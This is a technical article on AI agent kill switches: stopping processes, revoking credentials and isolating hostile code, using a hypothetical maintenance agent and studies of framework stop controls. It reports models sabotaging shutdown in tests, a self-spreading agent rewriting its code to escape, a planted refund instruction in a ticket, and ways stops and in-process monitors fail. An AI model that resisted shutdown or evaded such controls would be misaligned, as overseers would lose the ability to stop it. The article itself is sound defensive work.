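# Agent kill switches: isolating hostile code and revoking authority across distributed agents

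## What a kill switch has to stop

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools over many steps. It can search files, run commands, open tickets or change settings in a cloud account, often with nobody watching each step. An agent kill switch is a control that lets an operator or automatic monitor stop an agent and remove its power to act. Ending a program is routine, but stopping an agent is harder because it starts other programs and grants permissions while it runs, and many of these remain after the program that created them ends.

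Kill switches became a practical concern in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. By November, several security companies were selling products they called kill switches. However, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one of them would not shut it down.

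### The parts of an agent

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses a definition that became popular early that year, in which an agent is a model plus a harness, and the harness is everything except the model. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. When its output contains a request to run a command, the harness runs or refuses the command, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the process. The harness therefore determines what the agent can do, and telling only the model to stop doesn't change that. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, from Homeland Security Newswire, warns that such an instruction is worth little while the tools still work.

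The tools are the actions the harness offers: reading and editing files, searching, sending a message, and running a shell. The shell complicates a kill switch because an agent can use it to start any program the machine will run. The operating system tracks each running program as a separate process. The harness is also a process, but ending it does not generally end the processes it started.

Services accept credentials as proof of permission. Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells organisations to catalogue them before anything goes wrong, including execution roles, API keys, service accounts, chains of trust between services and delegation tokens. Many of these are strings, and a copy works as well as the original. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates revoking an agent's access as harder than offboarding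 a person. An employee leaves once, but an agent's authority may need to be revoked whenever a task finishes, a tool is removed, a prompt changes, its memory is poisoned or a key leaks.

An agent's memory is whatever it saves for later, such as notes, summaries and task lists. Lu warns in *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) that saved instructions, shared memory and altered configuration can keep affecting other agents and programs after the run that wrote them has ended.

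An agent may delegate part of its task, and some of its authority, to sub-agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) treats the sub-agents, and the software that coordinates them, as parts of one agent system. This grouping makes sense for judging security, but it can mislead whoever operates the kill switch, because the parts may sit on different machines and hold separate keys. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* warns that "killing the parent does not recall the children," so sub-agents may keep running after their parent agent is stopped.

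### An example: the maintenance agent

Suppose a company has an agent that keeps its internal software up to date. The harness runs on one server, the build host, and gives the model a shell. By mid-afternoon the agent has started a background test worker, a program that takes about forty minutes to run the company's test suite. It has also scheduled a job to retry failed updates at two every morning, and delegated work to two sub-agents on a second host. One sub-agent repairs code that breaks under new library versions, and the other sorts incoming tickets.

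These components should act on the company's systems only through three gateways, one each for the code repository, the ticket system and the cloud account. A gateway is one kind of enforcement point, a place that allows or refuses an agent's requests. The agent holds a credential for each gateway and has issued narrower ones to the sub-agents.

At ten past three the operator sees the agent preparing a change it has no business making, and ends the harness process. The main loop is over, and no new tool calls will come out of it. This is what the operator has left behind:

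| What is left | Why ending the harness does not touch it | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test worker | It is a separate process on the build host | It writes to disk and uses any credential it inherited |
| Scheduled job | The operating system's scheduler starts it | It runs at two in the morning and may relaunch the agent |
| Two sub-agents | They have their own harnesses on another host | They keep changing code and closing tickets |
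| Credentials | The gateways accept them until they expire or someone revokes them | Any holder of a copy can use them |
| Requests already accepted | They now sit in the queues of the repository or the cloud account | A merge or a deployment completes after the stop |
| The agent's saved notes | They are files | The next run reads them and resumes the task |

The accepted requests are in-flight work, meaning work that a service took on before the stop and that can still produce an effect after it. An effect here is a committed change outside the agent, such as a sent message, a written row or a payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the word "carrier" for any live or stored object that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority. Its list of carriers is longer than the table and includes timers, webhooks (calls that one service makes to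 another when something happens), reservations and retry records.

Stopping an agent can also trigger further activity. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. If the maintenance agent had set up such a program, the operator's action at ten past three would trigger it. Lu also notes that shutdown may not undo what an agent has already done, such as changing another organisation's system or sending information out.

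### Stopping, revoking and isolating

The term "kill switch" covers three different operations, each of which can succeed while the other two fail. Stopping execution means that the code no longer runs. Revoking authority means that services no longer accept what the code sends them. Isolating code means limiting what it can reach by putting it behind an isolation boundary, a barrier enforced from outside the agent's own software. The boundary applies whether or not the code is still running and whatever credentials it holds.

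Suppose the operator kills every process on the build host, including the test worker. Two minutes later, the code-repairing sub-agent on the second host merges a change, because its credential is still valid and nothing restricts what that host can reach.

Suppose the operator instead revokes all the credentials, and all three gateways refuse them at once. The test worker is still running and can still access the build host's disk. In November 2025, GitLab (2025) reported malware spreading through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, that destroyed the user's files if it lost access to the services it relied on. GitLab warned that a mass revocation of the stolen tokens could make thousands of infected machines wipe user data at the same time.

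The operator could instead cut the build host off from the network. Nothing on the host could then reach a gateway, but the worker would keep running, and anyone with a copy of the agent's keys elsewhere could still use them. The npm malware sent stolen credentials to repositories the attackers controlled, so isolating an infected machine afterward would not have revoked those credentials.

Vendors and researchers use "kill switch" for different mixtures of the three. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, as Axios describes it, blocks the credentials an agent needs, which is mainly revocation. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) also describes revocation, using a setting that the system checks at every authorisation, so the agent's next action fails even if its credential has not expired. This switch does not stop code that never requests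 authorisation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses "legal kill switch" for a principal's withdrawal of an agent's authority, which ends the agency relationship at common law.

CrowdStrike promises more for its AI Kill Switch, a November 2026 product. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, it stops the agent from executing, keeps it from relaunching on a host and bars it from the company network. But it stops agents at CrowdStrike's gateway first and on the machine itself only later, and CrowdStrike (2026) describes the launch as control over access to AI models plus a foundation for coordinated containment. Cutting off model access would stop the maintenance agent's main loop, but on its own it wouldn't stop the test worker, which never calls a model.

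### Careless code and hostile code

Most code that outlives a stop does so by accident. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used open-source agent frameworks, using small programs that contained no model. An operator would reasonably expect nothing further to happen once a run is paused, cancelled or out of time, but none of the six frameworks fully met that expectation. The tools were not written to resist being stopped, yet in some tests a tool finished its work after the caller had seen the run cancelled, and in others a tool took effect after the framework had reported a timeout.

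Some designs allow work to continue after a stop. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets the receiver of a cancellation ignore it; *Airlock* (2026) quotes the rule that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) allows background work to keep running after a stop if the harness tells the model that it is still running. The maintenance agent's test worker is probably a case of careless code, since it keeps running only because no one connected it to the stop.

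The harder problem begins roughly with compromised tools, which Khan does not try to defend against. Hostile code is code running under the agent that acts to survive or defeat a stop. It can come from any of the three sources of risk that NIST identifies as specific to systems built on machine-learning models: adversarial data encountered in training or use, backdoors planted in the model, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. It can also come from ordinary malware in a software package, as in the npm case.

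Whether a model would resist its own shutdown is more contested than whether malware would. Stanford Law School cites a University of California, Berkeley risk profile that reports models sabotaging shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. That result depends heavily on how the tests were set up and doesn't estimate how deployed agents behave, but it makes the model hard to leave off the list of possible sources. Stanford Law School adds that a model needs no malice to resist, only an objective that makes shutdown an obstacle to finishing the task.

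Careless and hostile code call for different defences. The main defence against careless code is an accurate inventory of everything the agent starts, so that the operator can end each item on it. Hostile code can start things that never appear in the inventory, alter it, or disable whatever reads it, which is why Lu requires that agents be unable to modify either the task records or the shutdown controls. An operator will often not know which kind of code is running, so for an agent with a shell and valuable credentials, it seems prudent to design for the hostile kind.

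### Two open problems, and an order of work

Two gaps keep operators from relying on agent kill switches today. One is that process-level revocation, which means ending the agent's operating-system process or switching off a permission check inside it, doesn't contain hostile code. Ending the process doesn't stop code that has already left it, and code that can alter the process can also alter the check.

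The other gap is that a revocation issued in one place may not reach every machine, sub-agent and service that still honours the agent's authority. In a counterexample by Zhu and Wang, an agent's work creates a message in a durable queue and a reservation with an outside provider before a shutdown. The controller then receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are true, but the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real effect.

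Deleting the remote worker doesn't fully solve the problem either, because in the paper's example it also serves a second, legitimate source of authority. The same situation could easily arise with the maintenance agent, for example if the ticket-sorting sub-agent also worked for the support team.

These gaps suggest an order for building the kill switch. The builder first needs a way to stop everything the agent is running on one machine, including anything the harness started and lost track of. The next step is a boundary that contains the code if the stop fails. The builder then needs to send the revocation to every enforcement point, withdraw any authority the agent has delegated, and check from outside the agent that all of this worked. No one can judge whether the kill switch is good enough to rely on in deployment until that check is done.

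During an incident the sequence may have to change. In Lu's example of the regular signal, the operator must disable the waiting task before stopping the agent. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by the software company Infinum, describes its plan for a later relative of the npm malware: take any infected machine off the network, copy its disk for forensics, confirm that no destructive trigger is active, and only then replace the credentials. Infinum never had to use the plan because its scan flagged no machines. That order would not be safe against the 2025 version, which, by GitLab's description, wiped a machine that lost access to both GitHub and npm, since unplugging the network cuts off both. Against that code an operator would have to freeze execution before cutting the connection, or at the same time.

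## Stopping the agent's running work on one machine

At ten past three, the operator of the maintenance agent has several ways to stop it on the build host, which differ mainly in how many of its processes they reach. We assume for now that none of the code is hostile, so the only difficulty is reaching all of it.

### From a cancel flag to a process namespace

The mildest control is a cancel flag, a value in the harness's memory that the main loop checks. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* compares two ways of checking it. Checking once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can start between the operator's stop and the next check. Checking before every tool start and every model request prevents this. Either way, the flag affects only code that reads it, and a tool that is twenty minutes into one long call doesn't read it.

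The operator can also send a signal, a short notification that the Linux kernel delivers to a process. The operator can request an exit with SIGTERM, and the program can close its files first or ignore the signal. SIGKILL, which no program can catch or block, ends the process and all its threads (the strands of work it runs in parallel) without running any more of its code. Its child processes keep running, and the kernel assigns them a new parent, usually process 1.

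A signal to a process group reaches a command and the programs it launched, because a child joins its parent's group when it starts. But a program can leave the group with a single system call, setsid, which programmers routinely use to detach jobs that should outlive their terminal. Interactive shells also give each background job its own group. So the long-running work an operator most needs to reach is also the most likely to be outside the group.

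Linux control groups, mostly used to limit memory and processor time, track processes more reliably. A new process starts in its parent's control group, and calling setsid doesn't move it out. Since Linux 5.14, writing 1 to a group's cgroup.kill file makes the kernel send SIGKILL to every process in that group and in any group nested inside it. According to the kernel's documentation, this also catches processes that are starting others at that moment, which a script that kills processes one at a time can miss. A process can leave its control group only if it has permission to edit another group's membership. Ordinary programs usually lack that permission, but programs running as root usually have it.

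The fifth mechanism is a process namespace, which gives a set of processes their own numbering, beginning with process 1. When that process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace. Each container normally has its own process namespace. The Linux manual says a process cannot change its process namespace after it starts, so the builder has to start the agent inside the namespace.

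Neither a control group nor a namespace covers work that another program does at the agent's request. If the agent uses the host's scheduler or container service to run something, that service starts the process, and the process belongs to the service's control group.

Suppose that the agent detached the test worker with setsid. The five mechanisms then have these results:

| Mechanism | Main loop | Test worker | Two o'clock job | Sub-agents on the second host |
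| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel flag | Stops at its next check | Keeps running | Still scheduled | Keep running |
| SIGKILL to the harness process | Ends at once | Keeps running under a new parent | Still scheduled | Keep running |
| SIGKILL to the harness's process group | Ends at once | Keeps running in its own group | Still scheduled | Keep running |
| Killing the control group | Ends at once | Ends at once | Still scheduled | Keep running |
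| Ending the process namespace | Ends at once | Ends at once | Still scheduled, unless the scheduler is inside the namespace | Keep running |

The operator has to delete the scheduled job separately and repeat the kill on the second host. The table omits credentials and accepted requests because ending a process does not affect them.

A control group is probably the best default on one machine. systemd, the service manager on most Linux distributions, already puts each service in its own control group and by default kills any processes left there when it stops the service. A builder who runs the harness as a systemd service therefore gets this behavior without writing any code.

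### What six frameworks do after a stop

Operators often use the framework's own approval, cancel and timeout controls instead of the kernel's. These run inside the harness process, so they can stop roughly what a cancel flag can. Khan measured how well they work in LangGraph for Python, its JavaScript port LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

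Each probe is the smallest workflow that could show a particular failure. Plain functions replace the model, because the probes test how the framework schedules work and a model would only add randomness. Each effect is one line appended to a log, and the log shows whether the effect came before or after the stop. Khan defined a violation in advance, so each run has a yes-or-no result.

The yardstick is a "barrier contract" with four clauses:

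- **B1, approval:** no effect that the approval gate covers happens between the pause and the decision.
- **B2, rejection:** an effect that the operator rejects never happens.
- **B3, resume:** each effect happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has seen the stop, no further effect of the run lands.

An effect counts as having happened once the tool can no longer take it back, for example once it has handed over an e-mail for delivery. No framework promises these clauses in a specification. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the documentation and practitioner guidance, and so describes a contract mismatch rather than bugs. One could object that the contract is Khan's own. The best evidence against this objection is an issue in which a framework maintainer tracks part of the missing barrier as a defect.

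| Framework | Sibling leak | Double execution on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
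| CrewAI | Has no gate before the action | No result | Yes | Yes, and the caller waits past the deadline |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even for asynchronous tools | Yes |

The sibling leak is the most serious of the four failures. A framework may run two actions from the same step in parallel. If one needs approval, the framework pauses only that action and lets the other continue. Suppose the maintenance agent requests approval for a deployment and, in the same step, sends customers a notice that the new version is live. The operator rejects the deployment, but the notice has already gone out. A faster response from the operator would not help, because the second action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could answer the approval request.

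Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to check how far the leak extends. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval took place during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later step did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. In LangGraph at least, a builder could avoid the leak by never putting an effect in the same step as an approval.

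According to its documentation, LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning, so an effect placed before the pause happens twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid this by keeping a record of completed work.

Whether a cancellation works depends on how the tool runs. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function while it waits for something, but not a function that is blocking a worker thread. The same tool can therefore stop cleanly if it runs asynchronously but still take effect after the cancellation if it runs in a thread, and the operator cannot easily tell which way it is running. Sending SIGKILL to the harness process would end the thread, but also every other run in that process.

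Timeouts vary the most between frameworks. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in run timeout in the versions Khan used, so the probes set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the tool's effect still occurred after that deadline. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished. The OpenAI SDK doesn't allow its built-in timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, which seems the least misleading of these designs.

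A more durable platform fixes only part of this. Khan ran the same probes on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that a workflow can survive crashes. Resuming no longer repeated the effect, but the sibling action still ran during the pause, and a tool could still finish after its timeout. Cancellation worked only for a tool that sent regular heartbeats, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its reply to them. The cancellation and timeout behaviour is a documented design choice in Temporal, so builders can plan for it.

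### Why 215 leaks in 1,200 runs is not an everyday rate

The probes show that a leak is possible. To see whether real models would cause it, Khan had four models attempt each of three tasks 100 times through LangGraph, with an approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. The leak occurred every time a model requested the consequential action together with another one, so the figure measures how often the models bundle their requests.

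The 18 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often ordinary runs leak, because Khan chose the three tasks for their tendency to produce the bundling, and the tools returned canned results. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark written by other researchers, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches of requests that included a consequential action, and none of those batches also included a harmless lookup. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. However, 9 of GPT-4o's 52 such batches contained two or more consequential actions.

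That caution comes from the models, and the frameworks don't enforce it. Khan also wrote five tasks that naturally need two actions, such as deploying a version and notifying people, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. The maintenance agent does this kind of work, so its rate could be well above that of a customer-service agent. Malicious input can also raise the rate. When Khan planted an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o bundled the refund with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, although Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

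There is little evidence from real deployments. Khan found thirteen public reports of stop controls failing, including one of a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or timed out. None of the reports describes an action that was carried out while a user was still deciding. An operator might never notice such an action, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that it does not happen.

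### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework that runs branches in parallel and pauses only the branch that needs approval has three options. It can hold back every effect in the step until the operator decides, which gives up the parallelism. It can let some effects happen before the operator decides. Or it can make each effect wait for a check that the step's own scheduler does not control. Khan grants that a framework could build such a check itself, but an external one works across frameworks without requiring changes to each.

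SoundGate, Khan's external check, is a small program that runs as a separate process. A wrapper around each tool submits the intended effect to the gate and performs it only if the gate answers with a release. The gate works through its rules in a fixed order:

1. It refuses the effect if someone has cancelled the run.
2. It refuses the effect if it has already released the same one.
3. It refuses the effect if the operator has rejected it.
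4. It holds the effect if it needs approval and has no decision yet.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect.

The first rule handles effects that arrive after a cancellation or timeout. The second handles double execution, and it needs a label that stays the same when a step runs again. If the framework generates a new label each time, the gate treats the repeat as a new effect and releases it.

With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs leaked, and the gate blocked the failures that Khan had measured in all six frameworks. On τ-bench, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. It refused none of the 20 legitimate writes, an encouraging result from a small sample. In a separate load test, saving each decision to disk so that cancellations survive a crash brought the typical delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. If the wrapper can't reach the gate,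 it fails closed and halts the agent's writes.

The gate does not end processes, so a tool can keep computing until it finishes even after the operator cancels its run. The gate also cannot recall an effect it has already released. Killing the control group complements the gate by ending the processes, but it does not stop effects that reach a service by some other route.

All of these results depend on complete mediation, meaning that every effect passes through the gate. One tool without a wrapper is enough to bypass the gate. Complete mediation is especially hard to achieve for an agent with a shell, because a wrapper around the shell tool submits the launch of a command to the gate but not what the command does afterwards. The test worker could use its inherited key to call the cloud account directly, and SoundGate would have no record of the call.

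Khan's remedy is to have the kernel refuse every network connection except the one to the gate. The five Python frameworks all passed their tests under this restriction, and a tool that skipped the wrapper got a network error. Forgetting a wrapper therefore breaks the tool, which someone will notice, instead of letting it act without approval. The network restriction does not cover shared files or local channels between processes, so Khan used separate kernel filters for those. Khan does not claim to stop a tool that exploits the kernel itself, which hostile code might do.

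### Stops that the harness reports but does not carry out

A harness's message that a task has stopped is weak evidence that it has. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems. They tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in fresh containers and inspected the process tables after each run. They found that a task id, the harness's label for a background job, identifies a wrapper rather than the process doing the work, so the harness can report a stop while the process keeps running. For example, if the wrapper is a shell that launched the real command, ending the shell leaves the command running, just as killing the harness leaves the test worker running. These results are tied to particular product versions, so an operator should repeat the check on the version in use.

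*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* breaks a stop down into conditions that a builder can test separately. Its author applied them to Crewroom, a desktop harness that the author also built:

| Condition | Status in Crewroom |
| --- | --- |
| No tool starts and no model request goes out after the stop | Passed its tests |
| The harness withdraws every open approval request | Passed its tests |
| The agent's helpers stop and report who stopped them | Passed its tests |
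| The model later receives only true statements about what happened | Failed in a trial |
| The process runs its closing routines and exits with the right code | Failed in a trial |

Passing the first condition does not guarantee that running tools will stop. In the trial, the author pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a thirty-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect. The harness exited after about thirty seconds with code 0, which normally indicates success. This happened in all three attempts. In a single trial of a timeout, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command went on to finish.

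Killing the harness outright worked better. In three attempts, a thirty-second command died with the harness, but the table of mechanisms shows why this is not reliable in general. In 15 of 88 other runs, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the harness exited. How long they lasted was not measured.

This is one builder's assessment of one harness, mostly from single runs with a scripted stand-in for the model. It is more useful as a set of tests than as an estimate of how other harnesses behave. The suggested test stops the agent at every phase, including before a request, during a reply, while an approval is open, during a tool call and while waiting to retry, and checks for live child processes after each stop. It repeats the stops during an open approval and a slow closing routine thirty times, because failures there may depend on timing. One of Crewroom's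 own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and the author found no cause.

An ordinary Stop button that leaves background work running suits someone who only wants to redirect the agent. A kill switch needs a separate command that kills every process in the control group, including the test worker.

### A stop procedure for one machine

The following order suits a Linux host on which the builder started the harness in its own control group and no code is hostile.

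1. **Record the time.** Every later check compares log entries and process start times with it.
2. **Prevent a relaunch.** Turn off the service manager's automatic restart and any host program that revives a dead harness. Delete the agent's scheduled jobs, and disable any program that acts when the agent's regular signal stops.
3. **Cancel the run at the gate,** if there is one, so that it refuses late effects during the remaining steps.
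4. **Choose between a clean exit and a fast one.** SIGTERM and a few seconds' grace let the test worker finish writing its files. If the agent is doing damage, skip this step. Stopping a systemd service normally includes a grace period, often 90 seconds, which may be too long.
5. **Kill the control group** by writing 1 to its cgroup.kill file.
6. **Look for survivors.** The group's cgroup.events file should read "populated 0". Then search the whole host for processes under the agent's user account, including any that the scheduler or a container service started.
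7. **Deal with what killing cannot reach.** Repeat the procedure on the second host, and list the requests that services accepted before the stop. Keep the agent's saved notes and task lists away from the next run until someone has read them.

The harness's exit code should not count as proof of success, and neither should a successful reply from the kill command, which only confirms that the kernel sent the signal. Several signs indicate that the stop failed or is incomplete:

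- **The control group stays populated.** A process may be waiting inside the kernel, often for a disk or a network file system, and SIGKILL takes effect only when the wait ends. If the process never exits, the operator may have to restart the machine.
- **A process under the agent's account started after the recorded time.** Something relaunched it, so step 2 missed a restart setting or a scheduled job.
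- **The harness took as long to exit as the command would have needed to finish.** The command probably ran to completion, as it did in Crewroom, and the operator should look for its effects.
- **The gate is still refusing requests from the cancelled run.** The effects are not getting through, but some process is alive and submitting them, possibly on the second host.
- **A service performed an action after the recorded time.** If it accepted the request before the stop, this is in-flight work. If it accepted the request afterwards, something still holds a working credential, and if the gate has no record of the action, that process also has a path around the gate.

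## Why stopping the process does not contain hostile code

The stop procedure for the build host assumed that no code on it would resist. Suppose instead that the test worker loaded a poisoned package at ten to three, so that hostile code ran under the agent's account for twenty minutes before the operator killed the control group. The group now reads "populated 0" and the worker is dead. The operator still can't treat the code as contained, for three reasons:

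1. The code may be able to alter the switch. A trust domain is a set of components that can alter one another, so compromising one compromises all. If the switch sits in the agent's trust domain, hostile code can disable it or make it report a stop that never happened.
2. The code can act before the stop arrives. Even a switch that nothing can alter has no effect on the twenty minutes before the operator used it.
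3. Some of what the code did lies outside the process, and ending the process leaves it in place.

Killing the control group mostly avoids the problem of an altered switch, unless the code gains root. It does nothing about the other two problems, because stored jobs, copied credentials, altered files and settings, and accepted requests all survive it.

### Controls built for accidents

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in 1972, with human users instead of agents. It wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them had to write and run their own programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) warned that a hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. Manufacturers had designed their systems for a benign environment, so the existing controls were meant to contain accidents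 and errors.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) argues that most systems of the time gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attack. It therefore rejects the inference that computers were secure because they already had to protect users from one another's buggy programs. A builder could make the same mistake with a kill switch by assuming that a switch that stops buggy code will also stop hostile code. Khan's probes and the Crewroom trials used tools that did not resist, so a switch that passes such tests may still fail against hostile code.

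The Air Force's work in those years led to the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it governs cannot alter it.
- It is always invoked, so no attempt gets around it. This is complete mediation.
- It is small enough to verify, so that people can analyse and test it thoroughly.

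A cancel flag fails the first two requirements because code in the harness can overwrite it and other code can ignore it. The size requirement is easier to overlook, but without it nobody can show that the other two hold. Even if a check scattered through a large harness were impossible to bypass, a reviewer would have no good way to confirm it.

### The confinement problem

A reference monitor controls what a program may reach. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to keep a program from passing on information it has legitimately received. In his example, a customer runs someone else's program on private data, and the program must not be able to send that data to the program's owner. For a kill switch, the private data includes the agent's credentials.

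Lampson lists several ways a program can leak data, and two of them bear directly on stopping an agent. The program can write the data to a permanent file, which the program's owner can collect long after the program has finished. It can also write the data to a temporary file that the owner reads while the program is still running, so the data has already leaked by the time the program ends and the file is deleted.

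Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. That would be enough, but he considers it impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. He therefore allows calls to programs that the customer trusts not to leak, and adds a transitivity rule that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. The maintenance agent calls the host's scheduler, two sub-agents and three gateways. Under this rule, its builder must trust or confine each of them, and killing the harness does neither.

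Lampson also points out that a leak is harder to notice than bad work, because a leak generally leaves no sign, while bad work shows up in the program's outputs. The operator saw the agent preparing an improper change at ten past three, but would have had no comparable sign that the test worker had copied a key at five to three.

Lampson's customer cannot take back private data once it leaks, but an operator can revoke a leaked credential, which makes the copy useless at every service that honours the revocation. Imperfect confinement is therefore enough for a kill switch, provided it limits what leaks and the operator can revoke the credentials that get out.

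### A switch inside the agent's trust domain

Many agent controls sold or published today run in the same process as the agent. One example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library that checks tool calls against a policy before they run. In the version available in May 2026, Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as "Application-layer middleware", not "OS kernel / hardware isolation". The page recommends running the toolkit above a separate infrastructure layer of containers, network policies and access management, which is meant to catch escape attempts.

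Outside researchers describe the toolkit in much the same way. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) write that the agents and the toolkit's policy engine share a single process trust boundary. They also argue that such middleware can't control what a child process does after a tool starts it. A wrapper around a shell tool leaves the same gap.

Microsoft's page lists two other limits that matter for a kill switch. The toolkit doesn't track which keys and tokens an agent holds, and it doesn't revoke them between tasks. So when the operator tries to stop an agent, it may still hold a key for work it finished hours ago. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, it allows every action while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies actions by default, and the toolkit does refuse an action if an error occurs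 during policy evaluation.

Despite these limits, the toolkit is useful because it can stop an agent that has simply picked a forbidden tool, which is probably far more common than an attack. But a kill switch built only on such a library depends on the continued correct behaviour of the process it is supposed to stop.

The weakness may be worst where the execution environment is also weakest. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 comparison of agent projects, found policy engines in all projects that isolate tools in containers, but in only 23 per cent of the others. It also reports that harnesses that run tools directly in the host process more often rely on light checks, such as asking the user to confirm or filtering commands. This is a correlation within one sample, but it suggests that builders who skip isolation don't usually make up for it with stronger checks.

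### Enforcement above the agent

The alternative is to put the control where the agent's code can't reach it. The containment appendix of *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) states this as a design rule. The researchers were testing a self-spreading agent that tries to gain root access inside virtual machines, and they assumed it could disable any protection installed there, such as a software kill switch, a firewall or a monitoring program. They were concerned about this because they had seen the agent rewrite its own code after failed attempts to break into or copy itself to a machine.

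Their rule is that all containment must be enforced from a higher privilege domain than the agent's, meaning one whose software can control the software in the agent's domain but can't be controlled by it. In their lab, the higher domain was the operating system of the host that ran the virtual machines. The network firewall and web proxy enforced containment there, so an agent with full control of a virtual machine still could not change them.

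The lab also had a control that did not meet this standard. Before starting, the agent had to obtain a launch permit from a service on the host. The service was out of the agent's reach, but the permit request was in the agent's own source code, where someone could delete it. The researchers therefore treat the permit as protection against an accidental launch on, say, a colleague's laptop, and state that it is not a security boundary. In reference-monitor terms, the permit service was hard to tamper with but not always invoked. Moving a kill switch to another machine can leave the same weakness if the agent has to ask that machine whether to stop.

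Even with the enforcement moved up, a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines could undo the containment. After the experiments, the researchers found that one firewall rule on the host was too loose. It would have let a process with root access in a virtual machine send one-way traffic to a few services on the host, though not open an ordinary connection to them. They rated the gap low in severity, published the correction, and reported that the experiments had proceeded safely.

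Researchers in less dangerous settings have arrived at the same rule. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) places a gateway between the agent's host and the system that controls the instruments. The gateway's restrictions apply whichever harness, tool server or script is running, and changing the agent's code can't remove them. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, restricts the environment rather than the agent and sends network traffic through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure. Before each run, automatic probes check that every restriction is active, and the run doesn't start if one is missing.

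The guidance for scientific facilities also recommends keeping credentials, where possible, in the service or tool that needs them. This prevents one kind of leftover, a copied key, because hostile code can't copy a key from an agent that never held it. If each of the maintenance agent's gateways kept the real credential and accepted requests only from a known host, cutting off that host would also cut off the agent's authority.

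Where containment has to be enforced depends on how much privilege the hostile code could gain. If the agent runs under an ordinary account, the build host's kernel has more privilege than the code and can restrict it. If the code gains root, it may also control the kernel and every other program on the host, so the operator needs to enforce containment from another machine or from beneath the operating system. If an agent runs a shell and installs packages from a public registry, its builder should probably plan for the loss of the whole host.

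### Evidence from a control outside the process

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, built and tested a control on this principle. Despite its name, it is not an operating-system kernel. It is a separate program that authorises or refuses each consequential action, and it has to meet four requirements:

- The control runs in its own process, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
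- It sits on the only path between the agent and the action, so the agent has no choice about using it.
- It fails closed. If the control is unreachable or gives an invalid answer, the action does not go ahead, and the agent will not start without it.
- It records every allowed action in a signed log that outsiders can verify, using a key that the control does not hold.

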